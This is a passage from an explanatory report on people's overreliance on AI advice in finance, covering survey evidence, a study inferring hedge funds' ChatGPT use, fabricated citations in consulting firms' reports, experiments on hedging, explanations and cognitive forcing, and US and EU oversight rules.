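Pearl's figure would count only losses even with the right denominator. In NerdWallet's survey, 39% of people who had acted on the advice said it helped, 29% said it hurt and 32% said it made no difference. The group was so small that the gap between 39% and 29% could be due to chance. The same person can also report both help and harm. In a survey of millennials and Gen Z described by Fortune (2025), 80% of those who had used AI for financial advice said it helped, and more than half had made a bad decision.

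Reports of gains have the same weaknesses. MoneyAge's *28 million adults using AI tools for managing money* states that users in the Lloyds survey saved an average of £399 a year by consulting AI. TechRepublic reports that this figure was the users' own estimate. Few people could say what they would have spent without AI, and a few very large guesses can raise the average.

Pearl's figure also lacks a comparison with other sources of advice. The CFP Board (2025), which certifies human financial planners in the US, reported a larger figure, with 39% of Americans saying they had lost $250 or more because of bad financial advice online. The two figures don't show whether chatbots are safer than the rest of the internet, because far more people have used the internet for advice, and for much longer. A fair comparison would measure the losses and gains of similar people who made similar decisions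 with a chatbot, with a human adviser or alone.

Finally, the Pearl survey doesn't show that the advice caused the losses. Pearl let respondents decide what counted as bad advice and didn't ask how they had lost the money. Suppose 100 people each put $2,000 into a stock fund because a chatbot recommended it, and the fund then falls by 6% with the market. All 100 could truthfully report losing $120 after following the chatbot's advice. But the advice may still have been good, most of them may be in profit a few years later, and some would have bought the same fund without asking.

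Surveys of accountants can make losses from AI advice seem far more common than they are. TechRound reports that half of UK accountants and bookkeepers in a survey by Dext, which makes bookkeeping software, knew of businesses that had lost money after following incorrect AI advice. The losses included fines, penalties and missed allowances, so the cause is clearer than in Pearl's survey. But if each accountant has 50 business clients and only 1.4% of businesses have lost money this way, about half of accountants will know of at least one case (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). Accountants are also more likely to hear about failures than successes, because businesses that receive penalties need their help.

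### Inferring ChatGPT use from hedge funds' trades

Market data avoid the problem of memory, since a fund's trades and returns are on record. The difficulty is working out who used AI. Goyal (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, reviews a study by Jinfei Sheng, Zheng Sun, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang that infers hedge funds' use of ChatGPT from what they bought and sold. It works roughly like this:

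1. Have ChatGPT score each stock from −2 (bad) to +2 (good), based on the company's earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors.
2. For each fund and quarter, calculate how much of the variation in its trades other information about the stocks can explain.
3. Add ChatGPT's scores and calculate the share again.
4. Treat the increase as the fund's reliance on ChatGPT.

Goyal assumes that step 2 explains 10% to 15% of a typical hedge fund's trading, and puts the average increase from adding the scores at 0.26 percentage points. For example, if other information explains 12% of a fund's trades, adding the scores would raise the total explained to 12.26%.

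The study found that hedge funds that relied more on generative AI had returns about 1.6% a year higher, but only after ChatGPT's release. Hedge funds with AI-skilled staff did better, while other kinds of funds showed no improvement. The timing is the main evidence that ChatGPT itself mattered, because a fund that had always been good at picking stocks should have done well before the release too.

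Goyal believes the central result but has several objections to the measure. The first is that adding any variable to this kind of calculation, even random numbers, almost always raises the share explained, so every fund appears to rely on ChatGPT at least a little. Sheng and colleagues test whether each increase is larger than chance would produce, and Goyal suggests using that test to sort funds into users and non-users.

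The measure also ignores whether a fund traded with or against the scores, so a fund that sold every stock ChatGPT scored highly would count as highly reliant. Goyal proposes counting only funds that traded in the same direction as the scores, then checking whether the stocks they bought because of a high score produced the funds' returns. The study currently links reliance to a fund's total return, which could come from other trades.

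Goyal's most interesting objection is that if ChatGPT's scores predict returns and hedge funds are good at predicting returns, the two should have agreed even in 2017, when no fund could have used ChatGPT. Yet measured reliance was close to zero before 2022. Either the scores or the funds must have been worse at predicting returns than people assume, and he asks the researchers to explain which.

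Causation is also uncertain, because funds chose whether to use ChatGPT, and early adopters may have hired better analysts or bought better data at the same time. The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that the scores merely stand in for older software that counts positive and negative words, but they can't rule out every other change a fund made in 2023.

Outages and bans can help show whether investors use ChatGPT to trade, because investors don't choose when it stops working. Researchers can compare trading during an outage with trading at the same hour on other days, or compare investors in a country that blocks ChatGPT, as Italy did for a few weeks in 2023, with investors elsewhere. A fall in trading would be good evidence that people had been using ChatGPT to trade. To find out whether they had been trading well, researchers would also have to compare the returns on trades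 made with and without access. Outages last hours, so they would provide little evidence about slower decisions, such as how to invest a pension.

Even if the 1.6% is right, it isn't a reward for deferring to ChatGPT. The share of trades explained rose by only 0.26 points, which suggests that ChatGPT was a minor input for the average fund. The 1.6% also doesn't conflict with the poor results Chen and colleagues got when they had GPT-4o rank stocks, because they gave the model past returns, while the scores in this study came from what companies' managers said.

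### Errors that finance staff think they have missed

One of the few sources on firms is a survey by Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 87% of respondents used AI daily or weekly to produce financial models and client presentations. When asked whether an AI error had reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year, 62% believed one had and 38% were confident that none had.

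The headline claims more than this, because the 62% are people, not firms, and an internal decision-maker isn't a client. Many of them also had no particular error in mind, since Randall reports that 46% answered "probably, but no one noticed". If that is 46% of all respondents, only 16% knew of an actual error. If it is 46% of the 62%, about a third of all respondents did.

Executives report fewer errors. According to *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026), a quarter acknowledged that AI errors in financial reporting had reached people outside the company. The lower figure is plausible because financial reports usually go through more checks than a client presentation, but it leaves out any errors the executives didn't know about.

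Macabacus also found that 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of senior staff, who usually review the junior staff's work. Randall sees this gap as a danger, but it could equally be a good sign, because a reviewer who doubts the work is more likely to check it. Safeguards before review are the weaker point, since 36% of frequent AI users worked at firms with no guardrails, such as approved tools or accuracy checks.

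### Invented sources at the four largest accounting firms

The best-documented failures come from firms that are paid to check other people's work. LeoDex's *KPMG* reports that Deloitte agreed to refund part of a 2025 Australian government contract after AI hallucinations turned up in its report. It also reports that EY retracted a cybersecurity report in May 2026 because AI had fabricated 16 of its 27 citations.

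KPMG followed in June, when it withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, the NHS and other organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, attributed the errors to hallucination. In July, the *Financial Times* found fabricated citations and misattributed material in PwC reports on AI and electric vehicles, according to Umesh (2026), *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*.

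The author is best placed to catch an invented citation, because they know which passages came from a model, followed by the manager or partner who approves the report. In EY's report, 16 of 27 citations were invented, so someone who looked up three at random would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one fake. It seems much more likely that nobody opened the sources than that somebody did and let the report through. If only one of the 27 citations had been invented, the same check would have had an 11% chance of finding it.

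KPMG's errors were also easy to catch, since its staff could have asked UBS whether the case study was true. We can only infer why nobody did. An invented citation looks just like a real one, so a reviewer who reads for argument and style won't notice it. Each reviewer may also assume that an earlier one checked the facts. In Skitka's flight simulator, adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors. Deloitte's client could also have checked the report, but a government pays a consultant for research partly so that it doesn't have to repeat the work itself.

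These cases show that review failed, but they are weak evidence about financial decisions. Most involve reports the firms published under their own names, and nobody has shown that a reader lost money by relying on one. They also involve the kind of error that is easiest to prove, since anyone can search for a citation and find that it doesn't exist. But if the finance director's £4.2 million forecast is wrong, the miss alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned badly or the quarter was unlucky.

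### Successes, silent errors and overrides

Public cases are a poor guide to how often AI advice goes wrong. A company has no reason to announce that it turned down a good acquisition on a chatbot's advice, and may not know that the advice was wrong. People also miss many of their own errors. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told WNYC that she asked an AI model how to structure her business when her husband joined it. The model confidently recommended one structure, then switched to another as she gave it more information. Someone with less background knowledge might have accepted the first answer.

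The most useful missing figure is how often staff override AI recommendations, which firms rarely publish. It would need to be reported with outcomes, because the same override rate is possible whether staff catch most of the AI's mistakes or few of them. Suppose a lender's staff override 50 of 1,000 AI recommendations, a rate of 5%, and 45 of those 50 were wrong. If the AI made 55 mistakes in all, the staff caught 82% of them, but if it made 300, they caught only 15%.

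## Experiments on reducing overreliance

A remedy for overreliance can leave people worse off if it makes them reject correct AI advice as well as wrong advice. It should reduce how often people follow wrong advice more than it reduces how often they follow correct advice.

Suppose a manager makes yes-or-no decisions with an AI adviser and at first disagrees with it on 100 of them. The AI is right on 70 of those and the manager on 30.

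| | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 56 | 24 | 62 |
| General warning that AI makes mistakes | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Remedy that helps the manager spot errors | 49 | 12 | 67 |

The warning cuts overreliance from 24 cases to 15, but it also leads the manager to reject 21 pieces of good advice, so the manager makes 12 more mistakes overall.

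If the AI is usually right, a remedy can do harm even if it reduces reliance on wrong advice more than on right advice. In this example, the AI is right on 70 of 100 decisions, so a fall of one percentage point in following right advice loses 0.7 correct decisions, while the same fall for wrong advice gains 0.3. The fall for wrong advice must therefore be more than 2.3 times as large for the remedy to help. If the AI were right on 90 of the 100, the fall would have to be more than nine times as large. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a firm might reasonably give up several small gains to avoid one ruinous loss.

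### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three remedies for overreliance on 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o advice of randomly varied quality and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with its most uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that left them to work out the answer.

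The remedies reduced overreliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, and only on the two logic questions, so the result may not hold for other logic questions. The guidance made people better at keeping their own answer when they should, but they took significantly longer. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose well.

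### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can express doubt about a particular answer, whereas a disclaimer is the same on every answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but".

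| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

The first-person phrase appears to meet the standard, since people did nearly 15 points better when the AI was wrong and no worse when it was right. However, the researchers hadn't planned this breakdown. The impersonal phrase had a smaller effect on overall accuracy, which could be due to chance.

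People who saw no AI answers did best overall, as expected given that the AI was no more accurate than chance. About 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers without hedges.

Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so people could not use them to judge whether an answer was wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points when the AI was right. If those rough estimates held elsewhere, random hedging would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers could improve accuracy much more than random ones.

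People in this group also did better on wrong answers that had no hedge (44% correct, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges), so part of the benefit probably came from general caution. The phrase also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies that sell chatbots a reason to leave it out.

### What models know and what readers think they know

To hedge the answers that are likely to be wrong, developers need a way to identify them, and the models' internal probabilities can provide one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the impressions of 301 people who read the models' answers.

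Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the models' internal probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who had read the models' usual explanations rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then had the models rewrite their explanations to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, although the extra length made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

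Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal probability by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. In these cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is promising but indirect, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence.

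Knowing better when to doubt a model also doesn't guarantee better decisions. When participants rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. They knew too little about the subjects to do better. Doubt is more useful to the finance director, who can check the order book.

### Wording, numbers and accuracy

Suppose a chatbot tells the director that sales will "possibly" fall below £3.8 million. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also tend to read such words as a higher probability when the consequences are worse. A director who expects a shortfall to lead to layoffs may therefore judge it more likely than a colleague does after reading the same sentence.

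The phrase that introduces an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's".

The language an AI replies in also matters. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) recruited 45 people who spoke both English and French, and similar groups for German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on exam questions when it used confident wording, and multiplied this error rate by the rate at which participants relied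 on the AI.

| Language | Relied on confident wording | GPT-4o wrong when confident | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the extra hedging may not protect Japanese users. The same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is more common in Japanese and so means less. A firm that has tested its chatbot's warnings in English can't assume they will work in Japanese.

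Rathi and colleagues call this overreliance, but their evidence is weaker there. The last column combines behaviour on geography questions with errors on exam questions, so nobody made those mistakes. GPT-4o's confident answers were also right 84% to 89% of the time, so relying on about two-thirds of them isn't obviously too much. That much reliance would clearly be too much for the smallest model they tested, whose confident answers were wrong 38% to 77% of the time, depending on the language.

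A number such as "a 30% chance" is less ambiguous than "possibly". However, Ulmer and colleagues warn that numbers can look more precise than the evidence justifies, and that people less comfortable with numbers may misread them. A clear number can also be badly calibrated. In the quiz by Sun and colleagues, seeing a model's inflated confidence made people more overconfident, so developers need to correct the figures before displaying them, for example with the conformal method.

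Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, combine the correction with the choice of words. Their system works in four steps:

1. Estimate how confident an answer sounds, or take a measure of the model's own uncertainty.
2. Adjust the estimate using a record of which earlier answers were right.
3. Find hedging phrases that convey the adjusted level of confidence.
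4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those phrases.

The method reduced calibration error by up to 58%. But language models, not people, judged how confident each phrase sounded, and the cross-language results suggest that human readers may differ. Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person expressions of doubt, but the company also warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with a system's actual users.

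### Explanations

An AI adviser's reasons might help people spot its bad answers. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read short profiles and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right.

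The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanation had less effect on reliance, possibly because its exaggerated language put people off.

More reliance on a fairly accurate AI would normally improve accuracy, but it didn't here. An unplanned analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it.

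A plausible reason is weak evidence because a language model can write one for almost any answer. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and gives a convincing reason for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing reason, the chance that the answer is right is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 0.71

The reason should raise the reader's confidence by only one percentage point. But people often treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of checking what it says, according to research cited in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021).

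Some features of an answer give readers better evidence of whether it is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce that reliance. For example, if 5% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones contain a contradiction, finding one should lower a reader's confidence in an answer from 70% to 28%. The study also found that clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

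Sources help most if people read them, but people don't reliably report whether they have. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a link on about a third of the questions but said they had used their own reading of the linked sources on about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source, since one participant reported assuming that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

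### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before the AI's answer can influence them. Buçinca and colleagues call such designs cognitive forcing functions. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

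The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The researchers reported the first two rows, and the third is an estimate based on the AI's error rate of three in every 12 questions.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (estimate) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

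With the forcing designs, people followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time, down from 64%. They did no better overall, because they also seemed to do slightly worse when the suggestions were right, which was much more often. At these rates, the designs would lower accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. That threshold is rough, but it suggests saving the designs for decisions where the AI is often wrong or a mistake would be expensive.

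These results combine the three designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, so they don't prove that deciding first works on its own. But Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves.

People found the forcing designs more complex. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for willingness to use them often, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a firm that picks the design its staff prefer could end up with the one that leads to more mistakes. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from the forcing designs in choosing the best replacement when the AI was wrong, although both groups got better at finding the right ingredient.

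Later experiments with language models do not settle whether it helps people to decide before seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues had every participant answer first, partly because people who see the advice immediately may be less engaged and follow it too readily. Their experiment therefore has no comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions instead. They had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that showed its plan along with a draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Combining the two exercises may have been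 ineffective or even harmful. People thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which also suggests that a remedy's popularity is not a reliable guide to how well it works.

A firm could test whether deciding first reduces overreliance by randomly assigning its planners either to record their own sales forecast before seeing the AI's or to see the AI's forecast from the start. It would then compare the errors in their final forecasts across many products, separately for cases where the AI was accurate and cases where it wasn't. The trial should run for months because planners may start to enter careless first forecasts over time.

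### Peer discussion

The remaining proposals have had little direct testing in business decisions. Peer discussion did better than ChatGPT in the Nvidia experiment, but no participants discussed the chatbot's forecast with their peers. A better test would cover many stocks or products and compare people who only use a chatbot, only talk to peers, do both or do neither.

The researchers should count discussion groups as well as people. If 300 managers talk in groups of five, the members of each group influence one another, so the experiment has only 60 independent groups.

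Another useful experiment would vary whether the members of a group had consulted the same model. Five colleagues who bring forecasts from the same chatbot may take their agreement as confirmation, even though the forecasts all come from one source.

### A second model as critic

A firm could have a second language model check the first one's advice for mistakes. Suppose the first model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the second flags 14 of the 20 mistakes but also 16 of the 80 right answers.

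| What the manager does | Correct decisions | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all the advice | 80 | 0 |
| Rejects everything the critic flags | 78 | 0 |
| Checks the flagged answers against reliable records | 94 | 30 |

This critic finds most of the mistakes, but it makes decisions worse if the manager treats every flag as a veto. It is more useful for showing the manager where to check, though less so if the two models share a bias, such as a fixed preference for differentiation.

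An AI critic might do better if it saw the data and the forecast without the first model's reasoning. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 assessed forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, with and without written explanations. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they seemed to make the models worse at flagging forecasts as unreliable when they were based on abnormal data. The models were used as stand-ins for human readers, so the study is weak evidence about people, but it is directly relevant to AI critics.

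A trial should compare a critic model from the same developer as the advising model, a critic from a different developer, and no critic. A fourth group should see the same number of flags, placed at random. If random flags help just as much, the benefit comes from making people check, and the firm doesn't need the critic.

### Asking for the opposite case

Managers can also ask a chatbot to argue against its own recommendation. Looking for hidden assumptions helped in the writing experiment, which gives some reason to expect this to help too, but participants there had to find the weaknesses themselves. A language model can write a persuasive case against good advice as easily as against bad advice, so the manager may become less sure of both.

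Researchers could test whether counterarguments reduce overreliance by giving managers business problems with known answers, half with correct advice and half with wrong advice. They would randomly assign managers to see the advice alone, see it with the model's argument against it, or see it and write their own argument against it. The counterarguments would be useful if they made managers abandon wrong advice much more often than correct advice. Counterarguments that cite facts from the problem, such as a lost customer, may work better than general ones about risk, so the trial should record which ones changed managers' minds.

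### Training staff

Training has had mixed results so far. In Skitka's flight simulator, it reduced one kind of error but not the other, and the consultants who learned to prompt GPT-4 may have done worse on the misleading case. Buçinca and colleagues cite research from medicine in which prompting doctors to think while making a diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

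A fair trial would randomly assign teams to learn either how to check AI answers or how to write better prompts, with equal time for each. Some months later, the firm would plant a few errors in the AI advice given to both groups and correct them before anyone acted on the advice. It would also record how often staff rejected sound advice, since people who have learned about AI errors may see errors where there are none.

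The trial would need about 170 independent responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in how often staff follow the planted errors. Colleagues who share an office tend to make similar choices, so in practice the firm would need more responses.

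## Oversight rules and practices in finance

Several financial regulators have already published rules or guidance on how firms should supervise AI, most of which rely at some point on a person checking the model's output. These mainly apply to regulated firms. A licensed adviser who passes on a portfolio from a chatbot is responsible for whether it suits the client, but if the client asks the same chatbot directly, there may be nobody with that duty.

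### When a chatbot's answer counts as regulated advice

In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires people who are paid to advise others about securities, such as stocks, bonds and funds, to act in their clients' best interest. Brokers have a similar obligation when they recommend an investment to a retail customer, and brokerage firms must supervise the staff who make these recommendations. All of these duties still apply when an AI model writes the first draft of the advice.

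It's less clear how the Act applies to a general chatbot. It exempts ordinary financial publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court let an unregistered publisher keep selling investment newsletters because their advice was impersonal. A chatbot's remark that stocks usually beat bonds over long periods is similarly impersonal, but a portfolio for a 58-year-old who has described her mortgage and pension is not. The developer could still argue that it sells a general-purpose tool and isn't in the advice business. The Act doesn't cover questions about budgets or credit-card debt, because they don't involve securities.

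EU law regulates personal recommendations about particular financial instruments. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances. "Buy this fund" may count, but "keep 60% in stocks" is too general. Much of the advice that GPT-5.2 gave in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues would probably also be too general, while the tables of ticker symbols that Winder and colleagues requested look more like personal recommendations. Whether a reply counts can therefore depend on how the user words the request. An investment firm that automates its advice remains fully responsible under EU rules for assessing suitability.

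The UK similarly regulates advice given in the course of business on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Customers of an authorised adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation, but people who lose money by following a general chatbot usually can't use the service. Since April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", suggesting products to groups of customers in similar circumstances without fully assessing each person. This could give people without an adviser an alternative to a chatbot.

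If the full duties applied to every chatbot, a developer might block questions about investing rather than assess suitability. Many of the people who ask these questions own no stocks and have little saved, and the audits found that broad advice from a recent model would improve their position. The case for regulation is stronger when a chatbot names products, especially if its owner earns more from some of them.

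### US brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body under government supervision, oversees US brokerage firms. Its annual oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, has a separate section on generative AI that greatly expands on the previous year's coverage, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's report creates no new rules. Firms already need written procedures for supervising staff, and DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) explains that FINRA expects firms to adapt those procedures as their use of technology changes.

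It suggests formal approval before a tool goes into use, testing for accuracy, and human review of outputs with regular checks for errors and bias. Firms should also consider keeping the prompts and replies, along with a record of which version of the model they used and when. The version matters because behavior can change from one to the next. In the audit by Ross and Lo, GPT-5.4 relied much less than GPT-4o on a client's stated risk tolerance. A firm that doesn't know which version produced a recommendation can't tell whether earlier test results still apply.

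Records also have gaps if staff use their own chatbots. If an adviser asks a chatbot on a personal phone a client's question and types the answer into an email, the firm will have the email but not the prompt. Debevoise recommends training staff and giving them approved tools to reduce this kind of use. That seems more promising than a ban, which would take away the approved tools while staff could still use chatbots on their phones.

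The rules on conflicts of interest are less specific. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts in the predictive technology they use with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The general duty to act in the client's interest still applies. A firm could breach it if its chatbot quietly favours the firm's own fund, but someone would have to notice the pattern across many conversations.

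### US banks

From 2011, the main US guidance on models in banking was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. According to the guidance, even a sound model can carry high risk if people misuse it.

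A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a statistical formula that a bank uses to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, but not a language model that reads the borrower's accounts and writes "low risk, approve", even though the language model is probably harder to test. The bank has to decide for itself which controls to apply to the language model.

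The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance remains useful as a description of good oversight. It recommends keeping an inventory of models, testing them before first use, naming the people responsible for each stage, and comparing a model's outputs with what happened. A bank that did this with a language model's forecasts would have the record it needs to widen forecast intervals that are too narrow. The guidance also recommends looking at risk across models that share data, assumptions or methods. The same concern arises if a bank uses one language model for its sales forecast, credit memo and strategy paper, because a single bias could affect all three.

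Its most relevant idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. This is a much higher standard than having somebody look at the output.

The regulators planned to follow up with a formal request for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Such a request imposes no rules (The Daily Record, 2026), but by June 2026 examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use. State agencies supervise about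 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative AI and agents, which the April guidance had left out. The framework follows a recent executive order in using the term "super intelligence", which covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots.

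The OCC's supervisory framework has 16 components, including permitted uses and internal audit. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. Still, banks have good reason to prepare for what they know their examiners will look at.

It describes a human on the loop as well as a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The suitable level of human involvement depends on factors such as the consequences of an error, whether the bank can reverse it, and how many decisions the system makes.

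The central principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences grow, however advanced the technology. For example, a simple program that can send payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is sensible, but it could lead a bank to underestimate the risk of a drafting tool. If loan officers accept 97% of a model's draft recommendations unchanged, the model may be making most of the decisions in practice. The risk rating may also depend on human oversight, so a bank could rate a tool as low-risk because a person reviews its output, then give that person little time to review it because the tool is rated low-risk. To avoid this circular reasoning, the bank would have to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

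The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a footnote states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Like most signatures on AI-assisted work, the footnote doesn't show how long the review took or what it changed.

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are increasingly concerned about "automation complacency", in which staff stop noticing the mistakes of a model that is usually right.

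### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and, unusually, names automation bias. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, detect unexpected performance and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Those people must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system.

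The main financial uses on the high-risk list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for their life and health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the credit category. Loans to companies, investment advice and sales forecasts aren't on the list, so most of the decisions discussed so far fall outside Article 14.

The rules for these uses don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The rules for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 (Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026 (the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly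 updated timeline). The requirement that banks tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still took effect in August 2026 (Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

*Automation bias in the AI Act* questions whether the Act's requirement to make people aware of automation bias will work. The Act puts this duty on the provider that builds the system, but automation bias also depends on the context in which people use it. For example, a provider can warn a loan officer about the bias, but it doesn't decide whether the officer has 20 files to review that day or 100. The lender will have some duties of its own, including choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The awareness requirement is also hard to enforce.

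Experimental evidence supports this criticism. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their automated aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Awareness that a system can fail may be necessary, but it is the easiest part of oversight to provide and probably the least effective by itself.

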